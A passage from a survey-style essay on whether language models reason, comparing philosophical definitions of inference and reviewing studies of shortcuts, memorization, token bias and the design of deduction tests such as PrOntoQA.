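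There is also a regress, which goes back to an 1895 paper by Lewis Carroll. Suppose that to get from P to Q you must also believe that P supports Q. If that belief works as an extra premise, you need a further belief that the two premises together support Q, and so on without end. Boghossian has since suggested that taking P to support Q is an intuition, which needs no justification. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, replies that a thinker would still have to combine this intuition with P to arrive at Q, which looks like another inference.

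McHugh and Way reply that, in the Fermat example, the Taking Condition explains one impossibility by another. It doesn't explain why an ordinary person can't take the axioms to support the theorem directly. Perhaps there are limits to how irrational people can be, but then the same limits explain why nobody can make the inference, and the Taking Condition adds nothing.

Smithies adds cases that seem to involve inference without taking. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!" You go to bed wondering whether your friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride because of the forecast, and wake up knowing that they will. Boghossian excludes toddlers mainly because we praise people for good reasoning and blame them for bad reasoning, but do not hold toddlers responsible in this way. Smithies answers that we do not blame toddlers for their actions either, yet they plainly act for reasons.

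The critics are more convincing if the aim is to cover everything that people ordinarily count as inference. But they don't directly support the claim that language models reason, because they still distinguish inference from one state merely causing another. McHugh and Way keep a weaker condition, that anyone who infers is committed to the premises' supporting the conclusion. It would be irrational, for example, to conclude from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence of such things. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, also looks for an intermediate view, an unreflective kind of taking that animals might be capable of.

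### Logical rules built into a mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, want a definition that psychologists can use, and they think unconscious inferences are as central as conscious ones. In one experiment they cite, people saw a conditional for two and a half seconds, then its antecedent for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that they did not notice it. This primed them for the consequent. When the experimenters flashed the consequent instead, it did not prime them for the antecedent. People had apparently carried out modus ponens unconsciously, without affirming the consequent.

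Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call such a step a bare inferential transition. The move from state A to state B is one if it meets three requirements:

1. A and B are discursive, which means that they have parts in the way a sentence has words. A picture of a banana can be cut up anywhere and each piece still shows some of the scene, but "bananas are often yellow" has a right way to be divided.
2. The system has a logical rule built into it, and A and B fit the two sides of that rule because of how their parts are arranged.
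3. Nothing else intervenes to produce B.

A rule is built into a system if, other things being equal, whenever a state fits the rule's "if" side, the system then produces a state that fits its "then" side. The system does not have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress does not start. A routine that always moves from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" does not count as having modus ponens built in, because its rule is about rain, while modus ponens applies to any sentences arranged in the right form.

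The main contrast is between inference and association. Someone might come to associate the thought that Donald Trump is president with the thought that the sun will one day explode, perhaps after a psychology experiment. Good arguments will not break the association, which fades only if the two thoughts keep occurring separately. Inference, however, responds to evidence. If you learned that bananas were really red and that you had been tricked, you would stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana.

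On this definition, success on a test is neither necessary nor sufficient for reasoning. A mind may have modus ponens built in but rarely follow it, because other systems interfere or memory is limited. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum class these failures as performance errors. Another mind may go from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" every time by association, without having the rule. A score can therefore be evidence about whether a system has the rule, but having it depends on how the system is organized.

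It is unclear whether the 300 systems meet this definition. They have rules that respond to an argument's form, and the definition does not require rules to be innate. But a language model turns sentences into long lists of numbers, which may not have parts in the required sense. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume that human thoughts have such parts, but acknowledge that some researchers disagree. If those researchers are right, people do not make bare inferential transitions either, which would be a reason to give up the definition rather than conclude that nobody reasons.

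### Procedures that ignore the subject matter

A less demanding approach requires a general procedure but not sentence-like parts. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes two ways for a step in a computation to be right. An image classifier's step from certain patterns of pixels to the label "train" is right only because those patterns tend to be pictures of trains, so it is no help in classifying pictures of cherries. By contrast, the step from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" uses a procedure that would also work for salmon that swim. Shea calls the first kind of computation content-specific and the second non-content-specific (or, more plainly, content-independent).

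Millière and Buckner use Shea's distinction to separate inference from association, although Shea was not defining reasoning. They treat bare inferential transitions as content-independent computations that meet extra requirements. At the level of arithmetic, every neural network is content-independent, because it multiplies and adds numbers in the same way for every input. Shea's distinction applies one level up, to the patterns of activity that stand for things such as trains. At that level, a network can learn content-independent procedures from examples, without an engineer building them in.

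A test that varies its subject matter enough can provide good evidence that a model's procedure is content-independent. A syllogism mentions three kinds of thing, so a list of 1,000 nouns gives about a billion ways to fill in a single form. A model that handles any of them can hardly have learned each one separately. But a content-independent procedure can still be a bad one. The rule "Answer 'invalid' whenever the word 'some' appears twice" does not depend on the subject matter, but it is not a rule of logic. This is why Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum insist that the rule be logical, and why Shea requires the procedure to tend to lead from truths to truths.

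The 300 systems meet this definition, since their rules are sound for the forms they cover. Shea also sees nothing wrong with content-specific computation. Matching a familiar input to an output takes a great deal of learning, but it is quick, and Shea thinks that human concepts are powerful because they take part in both kinds of computation. The same person can recognize a sparrow at a glance and deduce that Abe flies. So finding content-specific computation in a model does not show that it has no other kind.

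### A lower bound from animals

Buckner holds, contrary to many philosophers, that creatures without language can make rational inferences. His proposal, which Millière and Buckner call a lower bound on reasoning, is meant to include the flexible thinking of animals. On this view, an animal can make a practical inference by judging that its present situation resembles a certain kind of situation. It may represent the situation with something like a map and rely on rules of thumb that suit its surroundings. For a language model to reason in this sense, its internal steps would have to follow general procedures that respond to the structure of the input, not merely retrieve memorized answers.

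Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would probably find this too generous. They object that a similar view, held by the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, ignores a real division between logical steps and other rule-based processes, such as those in early vision. The objection carries some weight for deduction. A system that accepts arguments because they resemble valid ones could meet the lower bound and still accept an invalid argument that resembles them. Someone who wants to know whether a model can apply a policy to an unusual insurance claim will learn little from hearing that it reasons in this sense.

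### Reasoning as search

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search through intermediate steps until the solver finds a connection between the question and the answer. This definition concerns the course of the computation and leaves aside beliefs and sentence-like states. The paper separates reasoning from memorization and from what it calls comprehension. A model can use memorization to name the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something, because it has memorized the name "appeal to ignorance". It can use comprehension to answer that Sammy, who wanted to go where the people were, might go to "populated areas", because the words belong together.

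In their notation, the solver starts from a problem x and passes through a series of states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

The solver chooses each operation f based on its current state, and stops at the first state that passes a test, written H(x, sₖ) = 1. In a puzzle with chains of rules, for example, a state might be the list of claims that still need support. The solver picks a rule that would establish one of them, replaces the claim with that rule's conditions, and stops when only known facts remain. The number of steps can't be known in advance. A fixed five-step recipe would not be a search.

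This definition matters for language models because a network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps in a single pass. Nwadike and colleagues cite mathematical work suggesting that it cannot carry out arbitrarily long searches in one pass. A reasoning trace gets around this limit. In an idealized analysis, t written steps are enough to simulate any t-step computation. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate the written steps as well as the answer.

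This definition would be odd as a general theory of reasoning. It would exclude Boghossian's inference about the wet streets, which is too short to involve much of a search, and the 300 systems, if all they do is recognize a form and look up its verdict. Yet it would include finding a file on a computer, which Nwadike and colleagues give as an instance of search. They offer the definition as a tool for evaluation, and it is useful for that because it identifies which problems are worth setting, namely those that need more steps than the model could have prepared for.

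### The case that no definition fits

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that researchers should stop using the word "reasoning" for language models. Most definitions in the research literature amount to thinking about something logically and systematically. Højer contends that this describes nothing in how the models are trained or how they produce text, and that "reasoning" has become a name for output written in steps.

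To show the mismatch, Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, meaning that its next-token probabilities depend only on the current text. On this view, apparent logic is a regularity in these probabilities, and Højer proposes two ways to measure it.

Transformation invariance is about changes that should not matter. Let x be a prompt and t(x) the same prompt after a change that preserves its logic, such as swapping the order of the premises. The model is invariant to within ε if

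distance between P(· | x) and P(· | t(x)) ≤ ε, for every such change t

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a model must answer 1 for valid or 2 for invalid, and gives the right answer, 1, a probability of 0.97. With the premises swapped, it gives 1 a probability of 0.90. Each answer's probability changes by 0.07, so the distance is half of 0.07 + 0.07, or 0.07, and ε must be at least that large.

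Inferential invariance is about getting the conclusion. If a rule such as modus ponens leads from x to y, the model should satisfy

P(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

for every such pair, including the reworded ones. In the example, the lowest probability for the right answer is 0.90, so δ is at least 0.10. A perfect reasoner would score zero on both measures.

These are sensible measures, but Højer thinks excellent scores would show only that a model's probabilities are stable, not that it reasons. Højer's negative verdict rests on the training, which rewards the model for matching the statistics of its data and does not enforce any logic. Højer therefore recommends calling what models do "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalizing from a sample, on the grounds that the word has no psychological connotations. Boghossian's work makes it hard to agree with that claim about the word.

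Describing a language model as a Markov kernel leaves open whether the function inside the model contains any logical procedure. A conventional theorem-proving program on a computer with limited memory is also a Markov kernel, because its next state depends only on its current one. Its transition probabilities are all 0 or 1, and it applies explicit rules of logic.

The appeal to training is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. They do not dismiss facts about untrained models, such as the limit on what a network can do in one pass, which is set by its design, whatever its training. But "the model learned to make its text probable" does not explain how it makes the text probable, and one way to predict the end of a proof is to work out what follows. Højer grants part of this, saying that nobody knows whether language models can in principle enforce logical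 structure, and plans experiments on small models to find out.

### Taking ordinary descriptions literally

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, would take everyday words at face value, whereas Højer would give up the everyday word. They object to calling language models "just autocomplete". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but not only that. A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything the models do. Cappelen and Dever ask whether "everything" includes understanding questions and answering them. If so, the sceptic has admitted that the models understand, and if not, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

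Their positive argument starts from what users observe, for example that ChatGPT answers their questions. They deny that such reports are loose talk or pretence. They conclude that the models have beliefs and intentions, since answering a question involves both. If the argument succeeds, the obstacle that Millière and Buckner saw in the strictest definition disappears, and a model might even satisfy the Taking Condition.

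People make these observations by looking at the output, so someone who doubts that right answers reveal how a model got them will also doubt an observer who says that the model "worked it out". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends a more modest position. Ordinary practice gives a reason to ascribe beliefs and desires to models, since these need not involve anything very mysterious, but the reason can be defeated. The paper compares this to a tutor who credits a student with understanding arithmetic after some good test results, then learns that the student does no better than chance on other instructors' tests. In Bayesian terms, everyday descriptions help set the starting probability that a model reasons, which evidence can then raise or lower.

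### What each definition asks of the evidence

The table gives a rough verdict on the leading models under each definition. For definitions based on internal steps, the verdict follows Millière and Buckner, who judge that there is increasingly suggestive evidence, some of it from inside the networks, that models can meet these definitions in principle, if not always in practice.

| Definition | Could success on tests establish it? | What else is needed | Likely verdict on current models |
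|---|---|---|---|
| Taking Condition | No, since even perfect answers might not come from inference | Grounds for crediting the model with beliefs, and with drawing conclusions because of what it takes to support them | Doubtful, unless models have beliefs |
| Bare inferential transitions | No, since a system can match a rule without having it | Sentence-like states in the network and a logical rule that works on their parts | Open |
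| Content-independent computation | Largely, if the subject matter varies widely and no shortcut fits | Evidence that the same sound procedure is at work whatever the subject | Probably yes on some tasks, but not reliably |
| Lower bound | Nearly, if the problems are new | Evidence against memorized answers | Probably yes |
| Search | Partly, if the problems differ in length and are new | Evidence that the intermediate steps lead to the answer | Probably yes for reasoning models on longer problems, doubtful for answers given in one pass |
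| Thinking logically and systematically, as Højer understands it | No, because no output would count | A guarantee that the system follows logic | No |
| Ordinary description taken literally | Yes, unless something defeats it | Nothing at first | Yes |

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of the disagreement would disappear if people stopped using the word "reason". If the critic and the logician had to describe one of the 300 systems without it, both would say that the system learned from examples to apply a sound rule to each argument form, whatever the subject. They would also make the same predictions about its next thousand answers, so no experiment could settle their dispute, which is about the word.

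Two people can also share a definition of reasoning and disagree about a model. Suppose both define it as content-independent computation, but one thinks the model uses a single procedure for every subject and the other thinks it uses separate heuristics for familiar subjects. They will expect different results when a tester uses invented words or changes something inside the network. Their disagreement is factual and would remain even if they both stopped using the word "reasoning".

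Whether language models have beliefs is harder to classify. The answer depends partly on what we call a belief and partly on whether a model has stable internal states that guide its answers across different wordings of a question. Both issues carry over to the Taking Condition.

The choice of definition is not arbitrary. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hypothesize that bare inferential transitions form a natural kind, with their own way of changing in response to evidence, and psychologists could find that this is false. Other definitions suit particular purposes. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model for unusual cases should care whether its procedure depends on the subject matter. Someone asking whether a model could be to blame for a bad argument needs something closer to Boghossian's notion, since Smithies, too, thinks that responsibility requires the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

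The choice of definition also affects how much test results can count as evidence. Someone who accepts the Taking Condition and is certain that no language model has beliefs assigns zero probability to the claim that language models reason. Under Bayes' theorem, that probability stays at zero however many tests the models pass. Changing that person's mind would take an argument about belief rather than a harder deduction test.

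## How a model can give the right conclusion without applying logic

A right answer is weaker evidence of reasoning the more easily a model could produce it by other means, unless reasoning is defined in a way that excludes language models. Researchers have found several such means, sometimes by training a small model and seeing what it learns, and sometimes by altering test items until a model's answers change. Many of the models they used are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so it matters whether newer ones behave the same way.

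### Copying words from the premises

A base model can complete a valid argument by copying words that are already in the text. Chan and colleagues explain this with two mechanisms that other researchers had found inside language models. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to", the name-picking mechanism rules out "John", which has already appeared twice, and outputs "Mary". The sequence-copying mechanism continues phrases that have occurred before, so if a text contains "Harry Potter" and "Harry" comes up again, "Potter" becomes more probable.

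Suppose a model has only these two mechanisms and receives the text "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore". "Ann" has appeared twice and "Sam" once, so the name-picking mechanism outputs "Sam". The sequence-copying mechanism then adds "made dinner", the words that followed "Sam" earlier. The model has completed a modus ponens correctly. It would give the same conclusion, which would still be correct, if the first premise were "Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner", because neither mechanism depends on the words "if" or "and".

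If the second premise is instead "Sam made dinner", the repeated name is "Sam". The same two mechanisms then produce "Ann had lunch", and the model's output affirms the consequent.

To test whether real base models behave like this, Chan and colleagues combined 20 pairs of names with 380 pairs of activities to make 7,600 valid arguments, then made an invalid version of each by swapping the second premise. They ran 13 base models, the largest with 32 billion weights, on all of the arguments and counted how often the output began with exactly the sentence that copying would produce. Most of the models wrote that sentence for most of the valid arguments and most of the invalid ones, so they would have appeared to reason well on a test made up only of valid arguments.

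One exception was a small model from Google's Gemma 3 family, which usually wrote the predicted sentence for valid arguments but much less often for invalid ones. Chan and colleagues read such mismatches and found mostly garbled copies, with the wrong tense or two activities run together, as in "Ann had dinner". They count this as further support for their view. Garbled copies don't look like logic, but the two mechanisms don't explain why this model garbled the invalid arguments more than the valid ones. The experiment also recorded only what the models wrote, so it shows that they behave as if they were copying in this way, not that these mechanisms were responsible.

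Chan and colleagues do not accuse the models of committing a fallacy, because a model would have to be trying to draw a correct conclusion to commit one. A base model has only learned to continue text, and some of that text contains bad arguments on purpose. In one collection of training data, for example, Chan and colleagues found a passage that demonstrates a common mistake about supply and demand so that students can learn to avoid it. A base model that answers a multiple-choice question with "C" might likewise be about to explain why C is wrong. By the same reasoning, its right answers are weak evidence that it reasons.

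The argument applies only to base models. Chan and colleagues accept correctness as a fair measure of post-trained models, because the response in post-training examples always fulfils the request, and a special marker at the start of the response clearly signals that a successful answer should follow. Some developers also include such examples in pretraining, which makes the distinction between base and post-trained models less clear. Chan and colleagues reply that pretraining data still contains plenty of faulty reasoning, because nobody has tried to remove it.

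A post-trained model could still rely on copying, but a test with both valid and invalid arguments would reveal this. Copying works the same way for any names and activities, but it is not a sound procedure, so it does not meet the definition of reasoning as content-independent computation.

### Features that go with the right answer

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether a statement followed from a list of facts and rules. For example, given the facts that Alice is smart and cautious and the rule that anyone smart and cautious is sad, BERT had to judge whether Alice is sad. The adjectives came from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings had no bearing on the answers.

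Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's weights by hand so that the first layer sorted the text into facts and rules and each later layer applied the rules once more. This network solved every problem that needed ten steps or fewer, so if a trained BERT failed, its size was not the reason.

They then trained BERT in the ordinary way, on hundreds of thousands of problems generated by two methods. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random and then derives what follows. The answers-first method randomly labels each statement true or false and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can generate any problem in the set, and the right way to solve a problem does not depend on which method generated it. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in per cent, by the number of steps a problem needs.

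| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on a mixture of both samples did not solve the problem. The new model did very well on both, but when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the answers-first method to allow more alternative proofs, the model's accuracy on six-step problems was 55.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

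Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts BERT had learned, one of which was to count the rules. In the rules-first sample, most statements are provable in problems with more than 40 rules, and 92.7% are provable in problems with 80. Adding a rule can make a new proof possible but can never invalidate an old one, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable statements however they are generated. When the researchers rebalanced the training sample so that the number of rules did not help predict the answer for most problems, accuracy on six-step answers-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

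Removing every shortcut like this soon becomes impractical. There is no limit to the number of features one could combine, and balancing the data for one combination can mean discarding most of the examples. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of the statements are provable. If the rules also have a certain average length, the figure is 97.5%, and if there are also exactly 58 rules, it is 99.1%. Balancing that last group means keeping only one provable example for each unprovable one. Since 0.9% are unprovable, 1.8% of the examples remain, and one has to generate about 56 times as many as one needs.

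Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That may be a little strong. The model trained on the rules-first sample still scored 99.3% on two-step problems from the other sample, so it may have learned something that works for short proofs. But anyone who saw only its scores on problems like those in its training data would have badly overestimated it.

BERT was tiny compared with current models, and it learned this task from one artificial source. But writing out steps, as today's reasoning models do, does not fully prevent a model from relying on shortcuts. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) trained models to write out steps on problems with a planted shortcut, a signal that always agreed with the right answer. In one version, the signal was a number in the written steps that the model could copy. The model scored 100% while the signal matched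 the answer. When the researchers broke that link, it scored 7.0%, and 92.7% of its answers matched the signal. A model that saw only the text relevant to the current sub-problem still scored 87.3%. A perfect planted signal is probably easier to learn than the messy ones that occur naturally, so these figures show that models can fail this way, but not how often they do.

The obvious way to detect a shortcut is to remove it, and *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning by this test. An answer comes from shortcut reasoning if it is right when a hint or loophole is present and wrong without it. The test can find only shortcuts that the tester has thought of. Also, someone who accepts Buckner's lower bound, which includes rules of thumb, might call BERT's reliance on the number of rules poor inference rather than no inference.

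### Familiar wording

A model may also do well because it has seen the wording of a famous problem many times. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *A Peek into Token Bias*, which tested the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They define token bias as a predictable shift in a model's answers when the wording of a problem changes but its logic does not.

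Jiang and colleagues tested models with the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second option, though it cannot be more probable than the first, which includes it. Jiang and colleagues gave models this problem as a worked example, then set them new problems of the same kind. When they changed the name in the worked example from Linda to Bob, every model did worse on the new problems. GPT-4 and Claude also did worse on a well-known puzzle about racing twenty-five horses when it used other animals, such as bunnies, instead.

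Jiang and colleagues tried something similar with 200 syllogisms. "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly" is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly might not include any roses. They dropped "all" and replaced "some" with "a subset of", and most models were then less likely to judge the syllogisms correctly. The new wording is slightly flawed, because a subset in mathematics can be empty, which would make the conclusion trivially true. Few readers would take it that way, and if a model did, its answer would presumably mention it. In about half of their comparisons, models also did worse when the premises were attributed to a respectable source, such as Bloomberg or MIT.

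To decide whether such differences were due to chance, they compared the two versions of each problem as a pair. If a model gets both right or both wrong, the pair has no bearing on the question. Let a be the number of pairs in which it gets only the original right, and b the number in which it gets only the altered version right. If the change makes no difference, a and b should be about equal, and the test statistic is

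z = (b − a) / √(a + b)

Suppose a model gets both versions right in 120 of 200 pairs, both wrong in 30, only the original right in 40 (a), and only the altered version right in 10 (b). Its accuracy falls from 80% on the originals to 65% on the altered versions, and z is −30/√50, or about −4.2. Chance alone rarely produces a z above 2 or below −2.

This test compares a model with an ideal reasoner whose mistakes are random. It detects reliance on familiar words well, but failing it does not show that a model never reasons. People fail it too, because irrelevant details about Linda push their answers in a predictable direction. Recognizing a familiar kind of problem can also be part of reasoning. A student who recognizes a Linda problem and then applies the rule about probabilities has reasoned, provided the student would also have recognized it with Bob in place of Linda.

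Newer models still show some of this bias. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared well-known probability paradoxes with disguised versions that had the same structure. The models that answered without first writing out steps did worst, and many models failed to carry the right method over to the disguised version. Some stronger models recognized the original through the disguise, so their scores on the disguised problems may still partly reflect memory. Recognition also led to errors when the researchers changed the structure of a problem so that the famous answer, "switch", was no longer right, and several models gave it anyway. This result is particularly useful because familiarity and reasoning predict different answers here.

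### Memorized puzzles

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model has already seen the answers. Training data is contaminated if it contains test items or close copies of them. Outsiders usually cannot check for contamination because companies keep their best models' training data secret. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by causing the contamination themselves.

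They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says Sam is a knave, and Sam says they are both knights. If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Sam would be a knight. But then his statement would be true and Ann would be a knight, which is a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Sam is a knave. Puzzles with more people are much harder. Apart from OpenAI's o1, no model available at the time solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones. o1 solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles and 67% of those with eighteen people.

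Xie and colleagues then trained two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. When they tested the models on these same puzzles, GPT-4o mini got nearly all of them right. They then made a small change to each puzzle, for instance by replacing one person's statement so that the solution was different, and tested the models again. They defined a memorization score:

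memorization score = (puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after the change) / all puzzles

If a model solves 95 out of 100 puzzles and still solves 45 of them after the change, its score is 0.5, about what Xie and colleagues found for training puzzles with eight people. Changing the logic of a puzzle hurt performance more than most changes to its wording, so the models had not simply stored strings of words. When puzzles stated that knights lied, the models solved almost none. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associated knights with honesty too strongly to follow the new definition.

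Memorization does not seem to explain all of the models' success, because their accuracy on new puzzles rose during training along with their memorization score. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally helped with other numbers. Xie and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini on 10,000 puzzles with eight people, showing it the answers but not the working. It then solved 52% of new puzzles of that size, up from almost none. There are about 10²⁴ different puzzles with eight people, so it could hardly have seen the new ones before.

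Both can rise together because the memorization score is a model's accuracy multiplied by the share of its solved puzzles that it fails after the change. Suppose that early in training a model solves 40% of the training puzzles and fails 90% of those after the change, for a score of 0.36. Later it solves all of them and fails 60% after the change, for a score of 0.60. The proportion of all puzzles that it solves both before and after the change has also risen, from 4% to 40%.

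Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on puzzles whose answers each mislabeled at least one person as a knight or a knave. The model still got better at new puzzles, which it cannot have done by memorizing the answers. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the labels that were still correct. GPT-4o mini improved when up to half of the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

Changing a puzzle so that its old solution is wrong is a good test for memorization. Passing it rules out recall of that particular puzzle, but not shortcuts, which may work just as well on the changed version. The trained models' results are harder to dismiss as recall, because what they had learned also applied to puzzles and numbers of people they had not trained on. This is roughly what Buckner's lower bound requires.

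A model may also do something between memorizing and reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models probably perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data. On this hypothesis, a model has seen so many worked solutions that it can combine parts of them into a plausible new one without learning a general method. If so, it should succeed less often as problems become less like those in its training data. This is hard to test without access to the data, and a model that had learned a general method imperfectly might show a similar decline.

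### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also get the right answer by working out a rule other than the one the test was meant to measure. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this with 480 visual puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The models received the colours as numbers. OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right and people got 73%, but about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. This comparison is rough, since people saw pictures and about 19% of their rules were impossible to classify. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the middle colour, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found the rarest values,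 sorted them by their code numbers and took the second smallest, which happened to be right. The models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases examined. When o3 received pictures instead of numbers, it stated the intended rule more often than it produced the right grid.

These puzzles require a solver to discover a rule, whereas a deduction test usually supplies the rules, so the figures do not carry over directly. In both cases, though, testers can catch an unintended rule by setting more items on which it gives a different answer from the intended one. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles of this type, each with ten test grids. All the models tested were ones that anyone can download. The best got 63.5% of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of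 these failures will have been slips in applying the right rule, so it is useful to check the rules the models state as well.

In harder subjects, the trouble is often that a model finds an answer without deriving it. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, found that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers from leading models relied on guessing, numerical search or something similar at the step the problem was supposed to test. These figures come from an automatic judge that agreed with human experts on about 75% of solutions, while a judge that accepted every solution would have agreed with them on about 65%. The automatic judge also missed about four in ten of the shortcuts the experts identified, so Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

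Ren and colleagues say that the same technique can be legitimate in one problem and a cheat in another. For instance, trying out candidates is fine if one checks all of them, but not if one stops at the first that seems to fit while other answers are still possible. One of their own examples is doubtful by this standard. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model estimated the sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied nearby primes until it found six that worked. Ren and colleagues count this as a cheat because the model searched for the primes instead of deriving them by number theory. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so the model proved its answer when it multiplied the six primes and got the right product. The method would also work on every other problem of this kind, because six consecutive primes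 always lie around the sixth root of their product. It is a fairly good example of reasoning under Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning as search.

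## How tests of deduction are built, and what they can rule out

Designers of deduction tests have to think of ways to pass without reasoning and then make sure those ways fail. Each one they block makes a system that does not reason less likely to pass, so a pass becomes better evidence of reasoning. PrOntoQA is a good example because Saparov and He (2022) explained step by step how they built it in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. They used it to test GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Both models are long out of date, but designers still face the same choices.

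### From a chain of rules to a question

PrOntoQA uses one rule of logic, modus ponens, applied to kinds of things. If every cat is a carnivore and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. For each problem, a program makes up a chain of three to ten kinds, in which everything of one kind also belongs to the next, and gives some of them a property. It then puts an individual into one kind and follows the chain for one, three or five steps. It turns the rules and the question into simple English, usually with invented words. A short problem might read: "Every wumpus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is a dumpus. Every dumpus is not hot. Alex is a wumpus. True or false: Alex is hot." Alex is a tumpus, therefore a dumpus, and therefore not hot, so the answer is "false".

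The program can produce as many new problems as needed, so a model cannot have memorized the answers. The model may still have been trained on similar problems, especially now that the program is public.

The invented words stop a model from relying on what it knows about cats and carnivores. To measure this effect, Saparov and He also generated problems with real words, some with true statements and some with false ones such as "all mammals are cats". InstructGPT did much better on the problems with true statements, and on those it did no worse with five steps than with three, apparently because it could use its knowledge to skip steps. A test with only true statements would have overestimated how well it followed unfamiliar rules.

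About half of the questions have the answer "true", so a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50%. But InstructGPT could at first guess almost every answer. In the problem about Alex, only one sentence mentions being hot, and it contains "not", so a model can answer "false" without reading the rest. Saparov and He therefore added a distracting sentence to each problem, such as "Every yumpus is hot", about a kind unconnected to the chain.

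A model could get around this precaution because "yumpus" occurs nowhere else in the problem, whereas "dumpus" also occurs in another rule. The model could find the two sentences about being hot, discard the one whose subject never reappears, and answer from the other without following the chain. InstructGPT probably did not do this, though a stronger model might. InstructGPT's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing on five-step problems that listed the rules in the reverse of the order the proof needed. Adding a second chain that led to the yumpuses but did not include Alex would expose the shortcut. Longer chains would not, because the shortcut works at any length.

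The table lists the usual steps in building a test, including some that PrOntoQA lacks.

| Step | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Generate new problems by program | Memorized answers | Practice on similar problems |
| Use invented words | Knowledge of the subject and familiar wording | Shortcuts based on position, repetition or the number of rules |
| Compute the answer key by program | Credit for agreeing with a test writer's mistakes | A logic that does not fit ordinary language |
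| Balance the right answers | A habit of giving one answer | Other features that go with the right answer |
| Add distracting sentences | Searching for the words in the question | Noticing which words recur |
| Hold back longer proofs | A separate pattern for each length | Shortcuts that work at any length |
| Hold back some rules | A memorized verdict for each form of argument | General methods that some definitions do not count as reasoning |

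Each of Saparov and He's prompts began with eight solved problems that the program had generated in the same way as the test problem. They used only one rule and held nothing back from the examples.

### Who decides the right answer

In PrOntoQA, each question comes with a proof of its answer. Other designers label their items separately, and the labels can be wrong. The 2026 round of SemEval, a yearly set of competitions in language technology, included a syllogism task designed to separate logical form from subject matter. The organizers labelled each item for validity and for plausibility, meaning agreement with common knowledge. In one training item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, so the item is plausible but invalid.

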